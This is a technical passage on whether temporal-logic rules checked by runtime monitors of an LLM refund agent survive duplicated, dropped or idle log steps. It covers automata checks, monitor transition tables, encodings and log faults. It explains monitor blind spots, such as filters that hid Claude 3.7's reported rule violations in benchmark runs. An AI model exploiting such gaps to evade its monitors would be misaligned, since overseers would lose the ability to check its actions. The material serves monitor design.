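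Now suppose the rule is sensitive to repeated steps. Then there is a trace w, and a version w⁺ with extra copies of some steps, where one is in L and the other is in N. Since w⁺ is a stretched version of both w and itself, it belongs to both Instut(L) and Instut(N). Since w is a shortened version of both w⁺ and itself, it belongs to both Destut(L) and Destut(N).

For R2, w could be {approve}{refund} followed by empty letters forever, and w⁺ could be the same trace with two copies of {refund}.

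The check must apply the operation to both sets, because applying it only to L can miss a sensitive rule. For example, F(approve ∧ X approve) requires two approvals in a row. Repeating steps never makes a satisfying trace violate this rule, so Instut(L) and N are disjoint. But repeating a lone approval makes a violating trace satisfy the rule, so Instut(N) overlaps L and the rule is sensitive.

### The constructions on automata

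L and N are usually infinite, so a program represents them with Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces. It may have several transitions from the same state on the same letter, and some of its transitions are marked. It accepts a trace if at least one path that reads the trace uses marked transitions infinitely often. Standard algorithms translate LTL formulas into Büchi automata, so φ gives an automaton for L and ¬φ gives one for N.

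The closure construction implements Destut. Whenever the automaton can go from x to y and then from y to z on the same letter a, we add a direct transition from x to z on a. We mark the new transition if either of those two transitions is marked, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. The added transitions let the automaton accept traces formed by removing consecutive duplicate letters from traces it already accepted.

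The self-loop construction implements Instut. For each transition from x to y on a, we add a new state with three transitions on a: one from x to the new state, one from the new state to itself, and one from the new state to y. The automaton can now also read two or more copies of a where it used to read one. Stuttering may add only finitely many copies of each letter, so we leave the loop unmarked, and a path that stays in it forever doesn't count as accepting. If x or y already has a loop on a, we add nothing for that transition.

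To check a rule, we apply either construction to both automata and search for a trace that both resulting automata accept. The rule is invariant exactly if no such trace exists. Michaud and Duret-Lutz describe seven versions of the check, including some that combine the two constructions and apply them to only one of the automata.

### How hard the problem is

*An Algorithmic Approach for Checking Closure Properties of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Peled, Wilke and Wolper, 1997) proves that deciding whether an LTL formula is stutter-invariant is PSPACE-complete. A program can therefore do it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, but the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved in polynomial memory. All known algorithms for such hard problems take exponential time in the worst case.

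Checking whether an LTL formula is invariant is PSPACE-hard, because a program that does this can also be used to check whether a formula is satisfiable, which is PSPACE-complete for LTL. To check whether φ is satisfiable, take two different letters a and b, and write a new formula which says that the first letter is a, the second is b, and φ is true from the third position on. If no trace satisfies φ, then no trace satisfies the new formula, so it is trivially invariant. If some trace w satisfies φ, then abw satisfies the new formula but aabw, which only repeats the a, does not, so the new formula is not invariant.

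The worst case did not occur in Michaud and Duret-Lutz's benchmarks. The table gives the time Spot took to classify each set of 500 random formulas containing X.

| Propositions | Remove X and test equivalence | Closure of both automata |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 s | 0.60 s |
| 2 | 40.62 s | 1.89 s |
| 3 | Out of memory after 80 minutes | 5.94 s |

The old method was faster only for a single proposition. Most of the new method's time went into translating the formulas, so a second experiment timed the checks alone on 40,000 formulas with up to four propositions. Closing both automata was the fastest of the seven versions, taking 7.3 seconds in total and a median of 39 microseconds per formula. The slowest took 59.4 seconds. Closure was fastest because it adds no states, and Spot now uses it by default. R2 has only two propositions, so checking a rule of its size takes negligible time.

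### Running the check in Spot

On the command line, `ltlfilt -f 'φ' --stutter-invariant` prints φ if it is stutter-invariant and nothing otherwise. In Python, `is_stutter_invariant` first checks whether the formula contains X and builds automata only if it does.

If a rule is sensitive to repeated steps, its author will usually also want to know why. According to Spot's *Stutter-invariance checks and related functions*, `check_stutter_invariance` can return two stutter-equivalent traces, one that the automaton accepts and one that it rejects. Spot's notebook shows such a pair for GF(a ∧ Xb), which requires a to be true infinitely often with b true at the next step. A trace that alternates forever between { } and {a, b} violates the formula, because b is false after each {a, b}. If every {a, b} occurs twice in a row, the trace satisfies the formula.

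These checks assume infinite traces, and their results can differ for finite ones. The formula "X true" holds on every infinite trace, so it is invariant. But under Elkoussy and Perez's definition, X is false at the last step of a finite trace, so the formula holds exactly when the trace has at least two steps. Duplicating the only step of a one-step trace therefore changes the formula from false to true.

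### A test on the monitor's transition table

The designer of a monitor often has something simpler than a pair of Büchi automata, which is the deterministic machine that runs alongside the agent. Write δ(q, a) for the state that the machine enters when it reads letter a in state q. Suppose the machine is minimal, meaning that it can reach all its states and that, for any two states, some continuation (possibly empty) leads to different verdicts. Then stutter-equivalent prefixes always get the same verdict exactly if

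δ(δ(q, a), a) = δ(q, a) for every state q and every letter a.

In other words, repeating a letter immediately never changes the state. *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (2026) calls a letter idempotent if it satisfies the equation in every state.

If the equation holds, the machine is in the same state after ua as after uaa, for any sequence of letters u and any letter a. It therefore gives the same verdict on the prefixes uav and uaav, for any sequence v. We can turn any finite trace into any stutter-equivalent one by adding or removing one repeated letter at a time, and none of these changes affects the verdict.

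If the equation fails for some q and a, let u be a sequence of letters that takes the machine from its start to q. The machine is in different states after ua and after uaa. Because the machine is minimal, some continuation v leads from these states to different verdicts. So uav and uaav are stutter-equivalent but get different verdicts.

The next table applies the test to the monitor for R1. Each cell gives the state after one copy of the letter, then after two.

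| Current state | Letter contains verify | Letter contains lookup but not verify | Letter contains neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | satisfied, satisfied | violated, violated | undecided, undecided |
| satisfied | satisfied, satisfied | satisfied, satisfied | satisfied, satisfied |
| violated | violated, violated | violated, violated | violated, violated |

The two entries agree in every cell, so R1 passes.

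The monitor for R2 has to track whether the previous step was an approval. It starts in the state "no approval", moves to "just approved" after any permitted step that contains `approve`, and gives the verdict "undecided" in both states.

| Current state | Neither approve nor refund | approve only | refund only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no approval | no approval, no approval | just approved, just approved | violated, violated | violated, violated |
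| just approved | no approval, no approval | just approved, just approved | **no approval, violated** | just approved, just approved |
| violated | violated, violated | violated, violated | violated, violated | violated, violated |

R2 fails in the cell in bold. After an approval, the monitor accepts one refund and rejects two in a row.

All the other cells pass, so R2 is sensitive only to repeats of a refund step that isn't also an approval. Duplicate lookups, thoughts and approvals don't affect it. This result is more useful to a designer than a plain "sensitive" because it identifies which log entries must be free of duplicates. Michaud and Duret-Lutz note that their constructions can also test a single letter, by adding loops or shortcuts only for that letter.

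The test also works for monitors with counters, because the proof doesn't require a finite number of states. R4's monitor counts consecutive failures, so one failed call takes it from 0 to 1 and a copy takes it to 2. If the shop lets the agent collect several approvals in advance, R3's monitor can count the unused ones. It then fails the test on approvals as well as refunds, and a log that records one approval twice would let the agent make a second refund.

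### Limits of the table test

If the machine isn't minimal, passing the test still guarantees invariant verdicts, but a machine that fails may also have invariant verdicts. For example, a monitor for G ¬delete could switch between two equivalent "undecided" states at every step. It would fail the test even though its verdicts never depend on repetition. Merging equivalent states before testing prevents these false alarms.

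The test checks only the monitor's verdicts, which don't always determine which traces satisfy the rule. For a safety property they do, because a trace violates the property exactly when the monitor reports "violated" on some prefix, so if the verdicts are invariant, the rule is too. But the formula GF(a ∧ Xb) passes the test even though it is sensitive to repeated steps. No finite prefix can confirm or refute it, so its minimal monitor has a single state, which always outputs "undecided". If a rule is evaluated only after the run ends, the designer can use a machine that outputs true or false for the finished trace, and the same equation and proof apply.

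Checking the table takes little computation. The refund agent's five propositions give 32 letters, so R2's three states give 96 equations, most of them identical. Peled and colleagues also found that, for finite traces, the problem takes at most quadratic time if the input is a deterministic automaton. Building the automaton is harder, because its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Spot can build a monitor from a formula with `translate('mon')`. In a monitor based on progression, like that of Alamdari and colleagues, each state is the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy, so the test is whether progressing a formula through the same letter twice gives a result equivalent to progressing it once.

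A similar equation covers idle steps. If e is the letter of a no-op step, then inserting or deleting such steps never affects a minimal monitor's later verdicts if and only if δ(q, e) = q for every state q. When e is the empty letter, R1 passes this test but R2 fails, because a pause to think between an approval and a refund moves the monitor from "just approved" to "no approval". Siegel and Yan give algorithms, which they believe were the first published, for deciding a closely related question about LTL formulas and Büchi automata.

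### Duplicating steps in recorded traces

Some monitors have no transition table to inspect. The monitor may be a long program that queries a database, or an LLM that reads the log and gives a verdict. The designer can still test it by duplicating a step in recorded traces and checking whether the verdicts change.

We only need to test duplicating one step at a time. Peled and colleagues prove that if a property of finite traces is sensitive, then two traces that differ by a single duplicated letter get different answers. As in the proof above, we can turn any trace into an equivalent one by adding or removing one duplicate at a time, so if the two traces get different answers, the answer must change somewhere along the way.

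For example, the first six steps of the refund agent's trace satisfy R2. Duplicating any of the first five has no effect, but duplicating the sixth, the refund, produces a violation. The full seven-step trace already violates R2, and no duplication can make it satisfy the rule, so adding duplicates to that trace can't show whether R2 ignores repeated steps. Removing step 7, a copy of step 6, shows that it doesn't, because the remaining trace satisfies R2. A tester should therefore remove existing duplicates as well as add new ones.

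If repeating steps in a trace changes a deterministic monitor's verdict, the monitor is sensitive to repetition. It may still be sensitive even if every verdict stays the same, because the recorded traces may not include a situation where repetition matters. For example, a monitor for R2 would pass every test if no customer in the recordings ever got a refund directly after an approval.

Testing can settle whether a monitor ignores repeated steps only if the tester knows that the monitor behaves like a machine with at most n states, and nobody knows such a bound for an LLM judge. With a bound, u and v in the proof each need at most n − 1 letters, so the tester could run every trace of 2n − 1 steps, duplicate each step in turn, and compare verdicts throughout. Even for three states and 32 letters, that is about 33 million traces of five steps.

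LLM judges may give different verdicts on the same log, so the tester should first run the judge several times on the original trace to see how often its verdict changes. LLM judges also read the raw record instead of letters, so the tester has to decide what counts as a copy. If a copied refund call keeps its transaction number, the software probably recorded one payment twice. If it has a new number, the log records two payments. A good judge of R3 might accept the first log and reject the second, although both have the same letters.

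## How the encoding of tool calls decides what counts as repeated or idle

A copied refund entry and a second refund have the same letters only because the letters leave out the transaction number. Stutter equivalence compares adjacent letters only for equality. Merz's definitions, for instance, work for sequences of any kind of element. So whether a step repeats the one before it depends on which propositions the designer chooses.

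The choice of propositions doesn't affect whether a given formula is stutter-invariant. Suppose we add propositions that the formula doesn't mention. An invariant formula stays invariant, because traces that are stutter-equivalent with the new propositions are still equivalent once we delete them. A sensitive formula stays sensitive, because we can make the new propositions false everywhere, which keeps equivalent traces equivalent. The designer's choice does determine which steps of a log count as repeats, and therefore which English rules can be expressed by an X-free formula.

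### Refunds as events and as states

*State/event based versus purely Action or State based Logics* (2013) covers temporal logics for graphs with propositions on states, action names on transitions, or both. An LTL trace has a single letter per step, so the designer of a monitor has to decide what each letter includes.

Suppose the agent refunds $100 twice in a row. Under an event encoding, both steps have the letter {refund}. The second is a stuttering step, so no X-free formula can distinguish the two refunds from one. Under a state encoding, the letters could record the total refunded: `paid100` would mean that the agent has refunded at least $100 so far, and `paid200` at least $200. The state traces below begin with an extra letter that describes the account before the first step.

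| What happened | Event encoding | State encoding |
|---|---|---|
| One refund | {refund} | { }{paid100} |
| Two refunds | {refund}{refund} | { }{paid100}{paid100, paid200} |
| One refund, which the log records twice | {refund}{refund} | { }{paid100}{paid100} |
| One refund, then a thought | {refund}{ } | { }{paid100}{paid100} |

The X-free rule G ¬paid200 is false only when the shop has actually paid twice. Copied log entries and thoughts don't change the amount paid, so they appear as repeated letters.

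A monitor can detect the second refund here only because the refund changes the truth value of a proposition. An LTL formula has finitely many propositions, so a monitor can detect a change in the total only when it crosses a threshold the designer chose. If the only proposition were "at least $500 so far", the letter would never change in any of the four cases.

Repeated log entries can also change the verdict when the monitor computes the total itself. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor whose propositions can be about events or states. Call(T) is true at a step that calls tool T. Cnt(T) is the number of calls to T so far, Run(T) is the length of the current unbroken run of calls to T, and a rule can compare either number with a limit. The paper's example rule G(Cnt(t) ≤ 2) allows at most two transfers.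 It contains no X operator, but a log that records the second transfer twice violates it, because the monitor's counter goes up to three and the letter changes.

This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which is about repeated letters, not repeated log entries. But checking a formula for X is no longer enough once the letters depend on counters. The monitor's own counter goes up with every entry, including copies, whereas a total it reads from the payment service goes up only when money moves. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their counters rely on the surrounding software to report events faithfully.

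Elkoussy and Perez's language offers a similar choice between predicates. Before(t₁, t₂) compares the first call to t₁ with the first call to t₂, so later repeats don't affect it. CalledN compares the number of calls to a tool with a limit, so every repeat counts.

Some systems mix the two encodings. Kamath and colleagues record facts about the tools' state just before each call, such as whether a refund would go to the original card. If the agent refunds the original card twice, that fact is true before both calls, so it doesn't distinguish them. A fact like "the shop has not yet refunded this order" would, because it is true only before the first refund.

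Reading state takes extra work, but a monitor can't check some rules without it. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, using a library of 37 policy rules that the monitor could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that needed facts from the database.

A designer can also leave part of the labelling to an LLM. *MENTOR* (2026) uses one to turn the task and some tool outputs into labelled events. If the LLM labelled two identical outputs differently, an exact repeat would no longer be a stuttering step.

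### Stuttering steps in TLA

Lamport's TLA is a state encoding in which the author of each formula chooses what counts as stuttering. A letter is an assignment of values to variables, and a formula can refer to a variable's value now, x, and its value in the next state, x′. The notation [A]_v is short for

A ∨ (v′ = v),

where v is a variable or a list of variables. So G [A]_v requires every step to either satisfy A or leave v unchanged. A step that leaves v unchanged is a stuttering step as far as this formula is concerned, even if it changes everything else in the world.

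Suppose `total` is the amount refunded on an order and `status` is either "paid" or "refunded". The second refund changes `total` but not `status`. It is therefore a stuttering step for a formula with `status` as its subscript, but not for one with `total`. If `unused` is true while the agent holds an approval that no refund has used, R3 becomes

G [unused ∧ ¬unused′]_total.

Every step that changes the total must start with an unused approval and use it up. This rule is stutter-invariant and catches a second refund on the same approval. It doesn't apply to thoughts and lookups, because they don't change the total.

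Deleting a proposition from a monitor's letters can turn an ordinary step into a stuttering step, but never the reverse. *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) gives the example of a digital clock with tape over its minute display, where a step that changes only the minute becomes a stuttering step.

Some calls disappear in a pure state encoding. Stephan (2026), in *Stuttering*, a reply on the TLA+ mailing list, points out that if two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, nothing shows which one occurred. A lookup, a thought and a refund that the payment service declines all leave the customer's account unchanged. R1 is about lookups, so it cannot be written in terms of the account alone.

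### Why a no-op is not always a stuttering step

Under an event encoding, an X-free rule can still depend on idle steps. The formula a U b is true of the trace {a}{b}, because a is true until b is. Inserting a no-op between them gives {a}{ }{b}, which makes the formula false because neither a nor b is true at the second step. The two traces are not stutter-equivalent, because the empty letter differs from both neighbours.

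Under a state encoding, a no-op leaves the state unchanged, so its letter repeats the previous one and does not affect the verdict of X-free rules. At the start of a run, this holds only if the trace begins with the initial state. Otherwise, a thought before the identity check turns {verified} into { }{verified}, which changes the formula `verified` from true to false. With the initial state included, the same thought turns { }{verified} into { }{ }{verified}, which is stutter-equivalent.

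*Regular Representations of Uniform TC^0* (2023) uses the formal language theory term "neutral letter" for a letter e that can be added or removed without affecting membership in a set of words L, so that for all u and v, uv is in L exactly if uev is. A rule is no-op-insensitive if the no-op's letter is neutral for the set of traces that satisfy the rule. *Monadic Second-Order Logic with Arbitrary Monadic Predicates* (2017) gives the same definition in terms of prefixes, requiring that no continuation distinguish u from ue. This matches the earlier test for no-ops, δ(q, e) = q in every state q of a minimal monitor.

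A single until formula whose two sides are conditions on the current letter ignores no-ops if, at a no-op, its left side is true and its right side is false. R1, ¬lookup W verify, passes this check because a thought is neither a lookup nor a verification. The formula a U b fails because a is false at a no-op. F ¬refund, which stands for true U ¬refund, fails because ¬refund is true at a no-op, so the formula is false of {refund} but becomes true if one thought follows.

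Idle steps can also come from outside the agent. When Kamath and colleagues' system can't get a permitted call from the model within its limit, it adds a call to a special tool that only records an error message. If this happens between an approval and a refund, the refund no longer comes directly after the approval, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

### Duplicates and no-ops are separate questions

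Here are four of the refund agent's rules under an event encoding with one call per step. The new propositions `open` and `close` are true at calls that open and close a case, respectively.

- **R1:** ¬lookup W verify
- **R2:** G(refund → Y approve)
- **R3:** G(refund → Y(¬refund S approve))
- **R5:** G(open → ((open ∨ lookup) W close))

R3 requires an approval before each refund, with no other refund in between. In R5, `open` appears on the left of W because the step that opens the case must also satisfy the condition.

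| | Ignores no-ops | Depends on no-ops |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores duplicates** | **R1.** Only the order of the first verification and the first lookup matters. | **R5.** A second copy of an allowed call is also allowed, but a thought is neither `open` nor `lookup`. |
| **Depends on duplicates** | **R3.** An approval stays valid while the agent thinks, but the first refund uses it up. | **R2.** A thought or another refund can separate a refund from its approval. |

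Every cell contains a rule, so neither kind of insensitivity implies the other. Someone who has checked that a rule is stutter-invariant still has to check how idle steps affect it.

R5 is in the right-hand column because of how we wrote the formula. The English rule restricts which calls the agent may make while a case is open, and a thought isn't a call, so the shop presumably didn't mean to forbid it. R4, which allows no more than three failed calls in a row, depends on duplicates, but which column it belongs in depends on what "in a row" means. It belongs with R2 if a thought between two failures interrupts the row, and with R3 if only another call can.

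A rule that ignores both duplicates and no-ops ignores more than one might expect. We can turn {refund}{ }{refund} into {refund} by deleting the thought and then merging the two copies, so such a rule can't distinguish two refunds from one even when the agent paused between them. An X-free rule that depends on no-ops can. For example,

¬F(refund ∧ F(¬refund ∧ F refund))

forbids a refund, then a different step, then another refund. But as a payment limit it would be absurd, because it stops an agent that thinks before paying again and permits one that pays twice without pausing.

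### The automata of R3 and R5

The monitor for R3 remembers whether there is an unused approval. It starts in "no approval".

| Current state | approve | refund | no-op or any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| no approval | approved | violated | no approval |
| approved | approved | **no approval** | approved |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The cell in bold makes R3 depend on duplicates. One refund takes R3's monitor from "approved" to "no approval", and a second takes it to "violated". A no-op never changes its state. The monitor for R2 differs only in that a no-op or any other call sends it from its approved state back to "no approval".

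The monitor for R5 remembers whether a case is open, and starts in "no case".

| Current state | open | lookup | close | no-op | any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no case | case open | no case | no case | no case | no case |
| case open | case open | case open | no case | **violated** | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

In this table, reading a letter twice in a row leaves the monitor in the same state as reading it once, so R5 ignores duplicates. The problem is the cell in bold, where a single thought while a case is open triggers an alarm.

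### Removing no-ops before the monitor reads them

The simplest repair for R5 is to filter out no-ops before they reach the monitor. *Regular Representations of Uniform TC^0* calls the result the neutral letter extension. For any set of words L and any new letter e, exactly one set over the larger alphabet agrees with L on words without e and is unaffected by inserting or deleting e. So the filtered rule is the only one that ignores no-ops and gives the same verdicts as the original on traces without them.

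Filtering also changes what X and Y refer to. Y approve in R2 is now true if the last non-idle step was an approval, which is probably what the shop meant. This moves R2 into the same cell as R3, but the rules still differ because {approve}{lookup}{refund} satisfies R3 but not R2.

A step may be idle for one rule and essential for another. All three policies in τ²-bench forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful. A filter that removed messages to the customer as no-ops, since they call no tool, would have hidden all of these violations. Each rule may therefore need its own filter.

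Filtering also makes steps adjacent that weren't before, which matters if the software merges repeated letters as well. If it removes no-ops first, {refund}{ }{refund} becomes {refund}. If it merges repeats first, there is nothing to merge, and removing the no-op then leaves {refund}{refund}. R3's verdict therefore depends on which operation runs first.

And if an agent thinks forever, the monitor receives no further letters, so it can't enforce a limit on idle time.

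### Allowing no-ops in the formula

Instead of filtering the trace, the author can mention no-ops in the rule. With a proposition `noop` that is true at idle steps, R5 becomes

G(open → ((open ∨ lookup ∨ noop) W close)),

and R2 becomes

G(refund → Y(noop S approve)).

The new R2 requires an approval before each refund, with only no-ops in between. It still catches a duplicate refund, because a refund isn't a no-op. R3 has the same form but replaces `noop` with ¬refund, so it allows anything except another refund between the approval and the refund.

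The proposition `noop` is necessary because the empty letter can stand for either a thought or a call that has no proposition of its own. If R5 allowed empty letters, and the shop later installed a tool for deleting accounts without giving it a proposition, the agent could use that tool while a case was open without violating R5.

For the same reason, rewriting R5 as a list of forbidden calls is risky, although such a list would ignore thoughts automatically. Somebody would have to extend it each time the shop added a tool. If somebody forgets to update a list of allowed calls, the worst result is a false alarm.

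The repair leaves the trace intact for other rules, but rule writers have to apply it to every "until" and "next" that needs it. An "until" formula a U b becomes (a ∨ noop) U (b ∧ ¬noop). Rules with several nested operators become hard to read, and missing one operator brings back the original problem.

### Latching events into state

An event is true at only one step, but the labelling function can latch it, turning it into a proposition that stays true afterwards. For instance, `verified` could become true when an identity check succeeds and remain true until the customer logs out. Within one login, R1 is then G(lookup → verified), which doesn't need the until operator. In ContrAgent, context keys do this by carrying facts such as the caller's identity from one step to the next.

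Latching makes no-ops harmless because they don't change the latch. But it also discards how often something happened. If `approved` becomes true at the first approval and never resets, G(refund → approved) permits any number of refunds on one approval.

So for R3 the latch must reset. Take `unused` from the TLA version of the rule, read it just before each call and store it with the call. R3 becomes

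G(refund → unused),

which contains neither X nor Y. Now compare two real refunds with one refund that the log records twice, assuming that the payment service keeps track of which approvals it has used.

| What happened | Trace |
|---|---|
| Two refunds on one approval | {approve}{refund, unused}{refund} |
| One refund, which the log records twice | {approve}{refund, unused}{refund, unused} |

The first trace violates the rule and the second satisfies it, a distinction that plain event letters could not make. This distinction depends on the payment service supplying `unused`. If the monitor works out `unused` from the log instead, it treats the copied entry as a second refund and raises a false alarm.

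Using latches moves part of the rule from the formula into the labelling code, where a tool such as Spot can't check it. That code has to handle cases the formula doesn't cover. It should set `verified` only after the check succeeds, not when the agent requests it, and it must undo any update it made for a call that the monitor then blocked. ContrAgent, for example, removes a blocked call from the trace along with its counter updates.

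A full state encoding can change the rule. We could rewrite R5 as G [¬case_open]_account, where `account` stands for the customer's records, excluding the case's status. Every change to the account must then start when no case is open. Thoughts and lookups no longer violate the rule, but neither does any other action that leaves the account unchanged, such as reading another customer's file or sending an email.

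### Events as changes of a bit

An event can also be treated as a change in a state. Păun and Chechik call such changes edges, after the edges of electrical signals. They write ↑A for a change from false to true, ↓A for a change from true to false, and ↕A for a change in either direction. ↑A stands for ¬A ∧ XA, the part that made their formulas with X invariant.

An agent's tool software can keep a bit r that it flips each time it pays a refund and a bit p that it flips at each approval. Both start as false, and every log entry records their current values, so two refunds in a row have different letters.

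| What happened after one approval | Trace |
|---|---|
| One refund | { }{p}{p, r} |
| Two refunds | { }{p}{p, r}{p} |
| One refund, which the log records twice | { }{p}{p, r}{p, r} |

Stephan recommends the same technique for TLA+. If an action may leave every variable unchanged, the specification's writer can add a variable `tick` that the action flips each time it occurs.

To write R3 for these letters, let Δr be true at a step where r differs from its previous value, that is, (r ∧ ¬Y r) ∨ (¬r ∧ Y r), and define Δp in the same way. The rule is the old one with events replaced by changes:

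G(Δr → Y(¬Δr S Δp)).

Although it contains Y, it is stutter-invariant. If the encoding has one bit for each kind of call that the rule mentions, a stuttering step is one at which none of those calls happened. Repeating a letter in the bit trace is then the same as adding a no-op to the event trace, so a rule is stutter-invariant over the bits exactly when it is insensitive to no-ops over the events. R1 and R3 meet this condition, but R2 and R5 do so only after we repair them to allow no-ops.

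This also gives R3 a formula without X or Y, which was impossible with event letters. The bit r must stay false until p first becomes true, and after that r may change at most once while p keeps its value. The first condition is ¬r W p. The second takes four formulas, such as

¬F((p ∧ r) ∧ ((p ∧ r) U ((p ∧ ¬r) ∧ ((p ∧ ¬r) U (p ∧ r))))),

which forbids r to switch off and on again while p stays true. The other three cover the remaining starting values of p and r. The version with Δ is much easier to read, and an author can use it safely, since we know that it is invariant.

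Formulas with edges are easy to get wrong because ↑A is true one step before A becomes true. Chechik and Păun show this with the rule that P must not happen between event Q and event R. The obvious formula starts checking P too early. Their first correction fails when Q and R happen together, and their second misses a P that occurs just before R, so they need a third. They note that the "previous" operator, Y, avoids many of these complications because A ∧ ¬Y A is true just after the change. Spin didn't support that operator when they wrote, but a runtime monitor can.

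If the payment software flips the bit, a copied log entry carries the same value as the original. But if the monitor flips the bit whenever it reads a refund entry, it also does so for copies, which then can't be told apart from new refunds. A single bit can also fail when the log loses entries. Three refunds give r the values true, false and true. If the log loses the second entry, the third looks like a copy of the first, and the trace is missing two payments. A unique key for each payment would keep the third entry from looking like a copy.

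### Other agents in a shared log

When several agents write to one log, most of the steps a rule is checked against may come from agents the rule isn't about. Suppose agent A gets an approval, agent B looks up an unrelated order, and A then issues the refund. A did exactly what R2 requires, but R2 is false of the shared log because of B's lookup, which is a no-op for a rule about A.

Giving each agent its own propositions, such as `refund_A` and `refund_B`, prevents the monitor from attributing B's calls to A, but B's steps can still affect the verdict on A. In a rule about A, B's steps would have the empty letter, which is enough to violate R2 and R5. Whether B's step falls between two of A's steps depends on timing, so the same behaviour by A could pass one day and fail the next. R1 and R3 are unaffected because they ignore no-ops.

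The fixes for no-ops also work here. A monitor for A can filter out B's steps, and Xiao and colleagues do something similar by treating other agents' actions as part of the environment. In ContrAgent, X refers to the monitored agent's own next action. But some rules about A depend on B's steps. If B is a supervisor that approves refunds, filtering out all of B's steps would remove the approvals, and every refund by A would look unauthorised. The filter has to keep every step that the rule mentions, whichever agent took it.

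Temporary flags are particularly unreliable with several agents. Păun and Chechik describe the common practice of signalling an event by setting an extra variable to true and then resetting it to false. When several processes are running, others can take steps before the reset, so the variable can stay true for several states after a single event. If agent A raises a `refund` flag and agent B makes two calls before A clears it, a monitor that reads the flag at each step finds it true three times. An X-free rule treats the three steps as one if B's calls change nothing else in the letters, but a counter would record three refunds. If each refund flips a bit instead, the bit changes only once per refund, however many steps B takes.

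## What happens to a verdict when steps are duplicated, dropped or corrupted in the log

A faulty log can also make a monitor give a wrong verdict. Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, gets an approval and issues one refund. Its trace is {verify}{lookup}{approve}{refund}, which breaks none of the five rules. But the monitor for R3 reports a violation if the logging software writes the refund twice, and the monitor for R1 reports one if the software loses the verify record.

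Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister worked out which verdicts survive such faults in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* (2021), which extends their 2019 conference paper. Their examples come from remote monitoring, not AI agents. Data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover reaches Earth out of order, and some low-priority messages arrive days late. Hardware that streams debugging data from a chip can lose events during a burst.

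### Four kinds of fault

A mutation models a fault as a relation between the finite trace that a system produced and the trace that its monitor received. Each of the four basic mutations changes the trace in one place.

| Mutation | Change | Log of the correct run above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutter | x becomes xx | {verify}{lookup}{approve}{refund}{refund} | R3 violated |
| Loss | x disappears | {lookup}{approve}{refund} | R1 violated |
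| Corruption | x becomes any letter y | {verify}{lookup}{approve}{delete} | G ¬delete violated |
| Out-of-order | xy becomes yx | {lookup}{verify}{approve}{refund} | R1 violated |

All four results are false alarms. A channel may combine several mutations and apply them any number of times. The monitor's designer knows which mutations are possible but not where they happened.

If a channel can drop, duplicate and corrupt steps without limit, it can turn any non-empty trace into any other. Dropping and duplicating steps changes the trace's length, and corruption can then replace each step with a different one. The resulting log is compatible with anything the agent might have done, so the designer has to assume that at least one of these errors is limited or can't happen.

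### Immunity

A property is immune to a mutation if the mutation cannot change the monitor's verdict on any possible trace, including traces that agents are unlikely to produce.

Kauffman and colleagues prove that a property immune to one application of a mutation is immune to any number of applications. Let σ₀ be the original trace and σₖ the trace that the monitor receives after k applications, where each trace from σ₁ to σₖ comes from the one before it by a single application. Immunity to one application gives each trace the same verdict as the one before it, so σₖ gets the same verdict as σ₀. The converse follows directly, because their definition of "k applications" includes the case where only one of them changes anything.

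So any rule that is immune to one duplicate is also immune to two. R4, which allows three failed calls in a row, isn't immune to even one. A duplicate does no harm in a log with a single failure, but duplicating one of three consecutive failures causes a false alarm.

We can check each kind of immunity on the transition table of a minimal deterministic monitor. The proof is the same as for repeated letters. As before, δ(q, x) is the state the monitor enters when it reads x in state q.

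| Mutation | The rule is immune exactly if, for all states q and letters x and y |
|---|---|
| Stutter | δ(δ(q, x), x) = δ(q, x) |
| Loss | δ(q, x) = q |
| Corruption | δ(q, x) = δ(q, y) |
| Out-of-order | δ(δ(q, x), y) = δ(δ(q, y), x) |

A monitor that satisfies the equation for loss never leaves its starting state and gives the same verdict on every log, so no useful rule is immune to loss. The equation for corruption is almost as restrictive, because it makes the state depend only on how many letters the monitor has read. If the monitor reported "violated" after some number of letters, it would do so for every trace of that length, and no trace could satisfy the rule.

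Reordering is less destructive. R1 fails the test because a verification followed by a lookup gives "satisfied", while the opposite order gives "violated". But G ¬delete passes because swapping two steps doesn't change whether either is a deletion.

Kauffman and colleagues also give an algorithm that works on monitors that aren't minimal. From each reachable state, it runs the monitor on the original letters and on the mutated ones, and puts the two resulting states in the same group. It then groups the successors of grouped states, merging groups until nothing changes. The rule is immune exactly when all the states in each group have the same verdict. For mutations that affect only one or two letters, the running time is close to linear in the number of states.

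Real channels often lose some kinds of messages and not others, and the algorithm can handle this because it accepts custom mutations. Suppose a busy logger always records approvals and refunds but sometimes drops thoughts and lookups. The equation for loss then has to hold only for the letters that can disappear. R3's monitor satisfies it, since neither a thought nor a lookup changes its state. R1's monitor doesn't, because a missing lookup might be the violation. If only no-ops can disappear, the equation is the earlier test for no-op-insensitivity.

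### Proximate properties

A property is proximate if duplicating one step of some infinite trace changes whether the trace satisfies the property. For example, R2 is proximate because a refund may follow an approval but not another refund.

Kauffman and colleagues prove that every property that isn't proximate is immune to stutter. Let u be a finite prefix and u′ the same prefix with one letter doubled. If the property isn't proximate, the trace uv satisfies it if and only if u′v does, for every continuation v. So every continuation of u violates the property if and only if every continuation of u′ does, and the same holds for satisfaction. The two prefixes therefore get the same verdict, and immunity to one duplicate implies immunity to any number.

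The converse is false, because a monitor may never reach a verdict that a duplicate could change. The property (X a) ↔ GF b is proximate, since duplicating the first step can change whether X a is true. But no finite prefix determines whether b will be true infinitely often, so the monitor returns "undecided" on every log.

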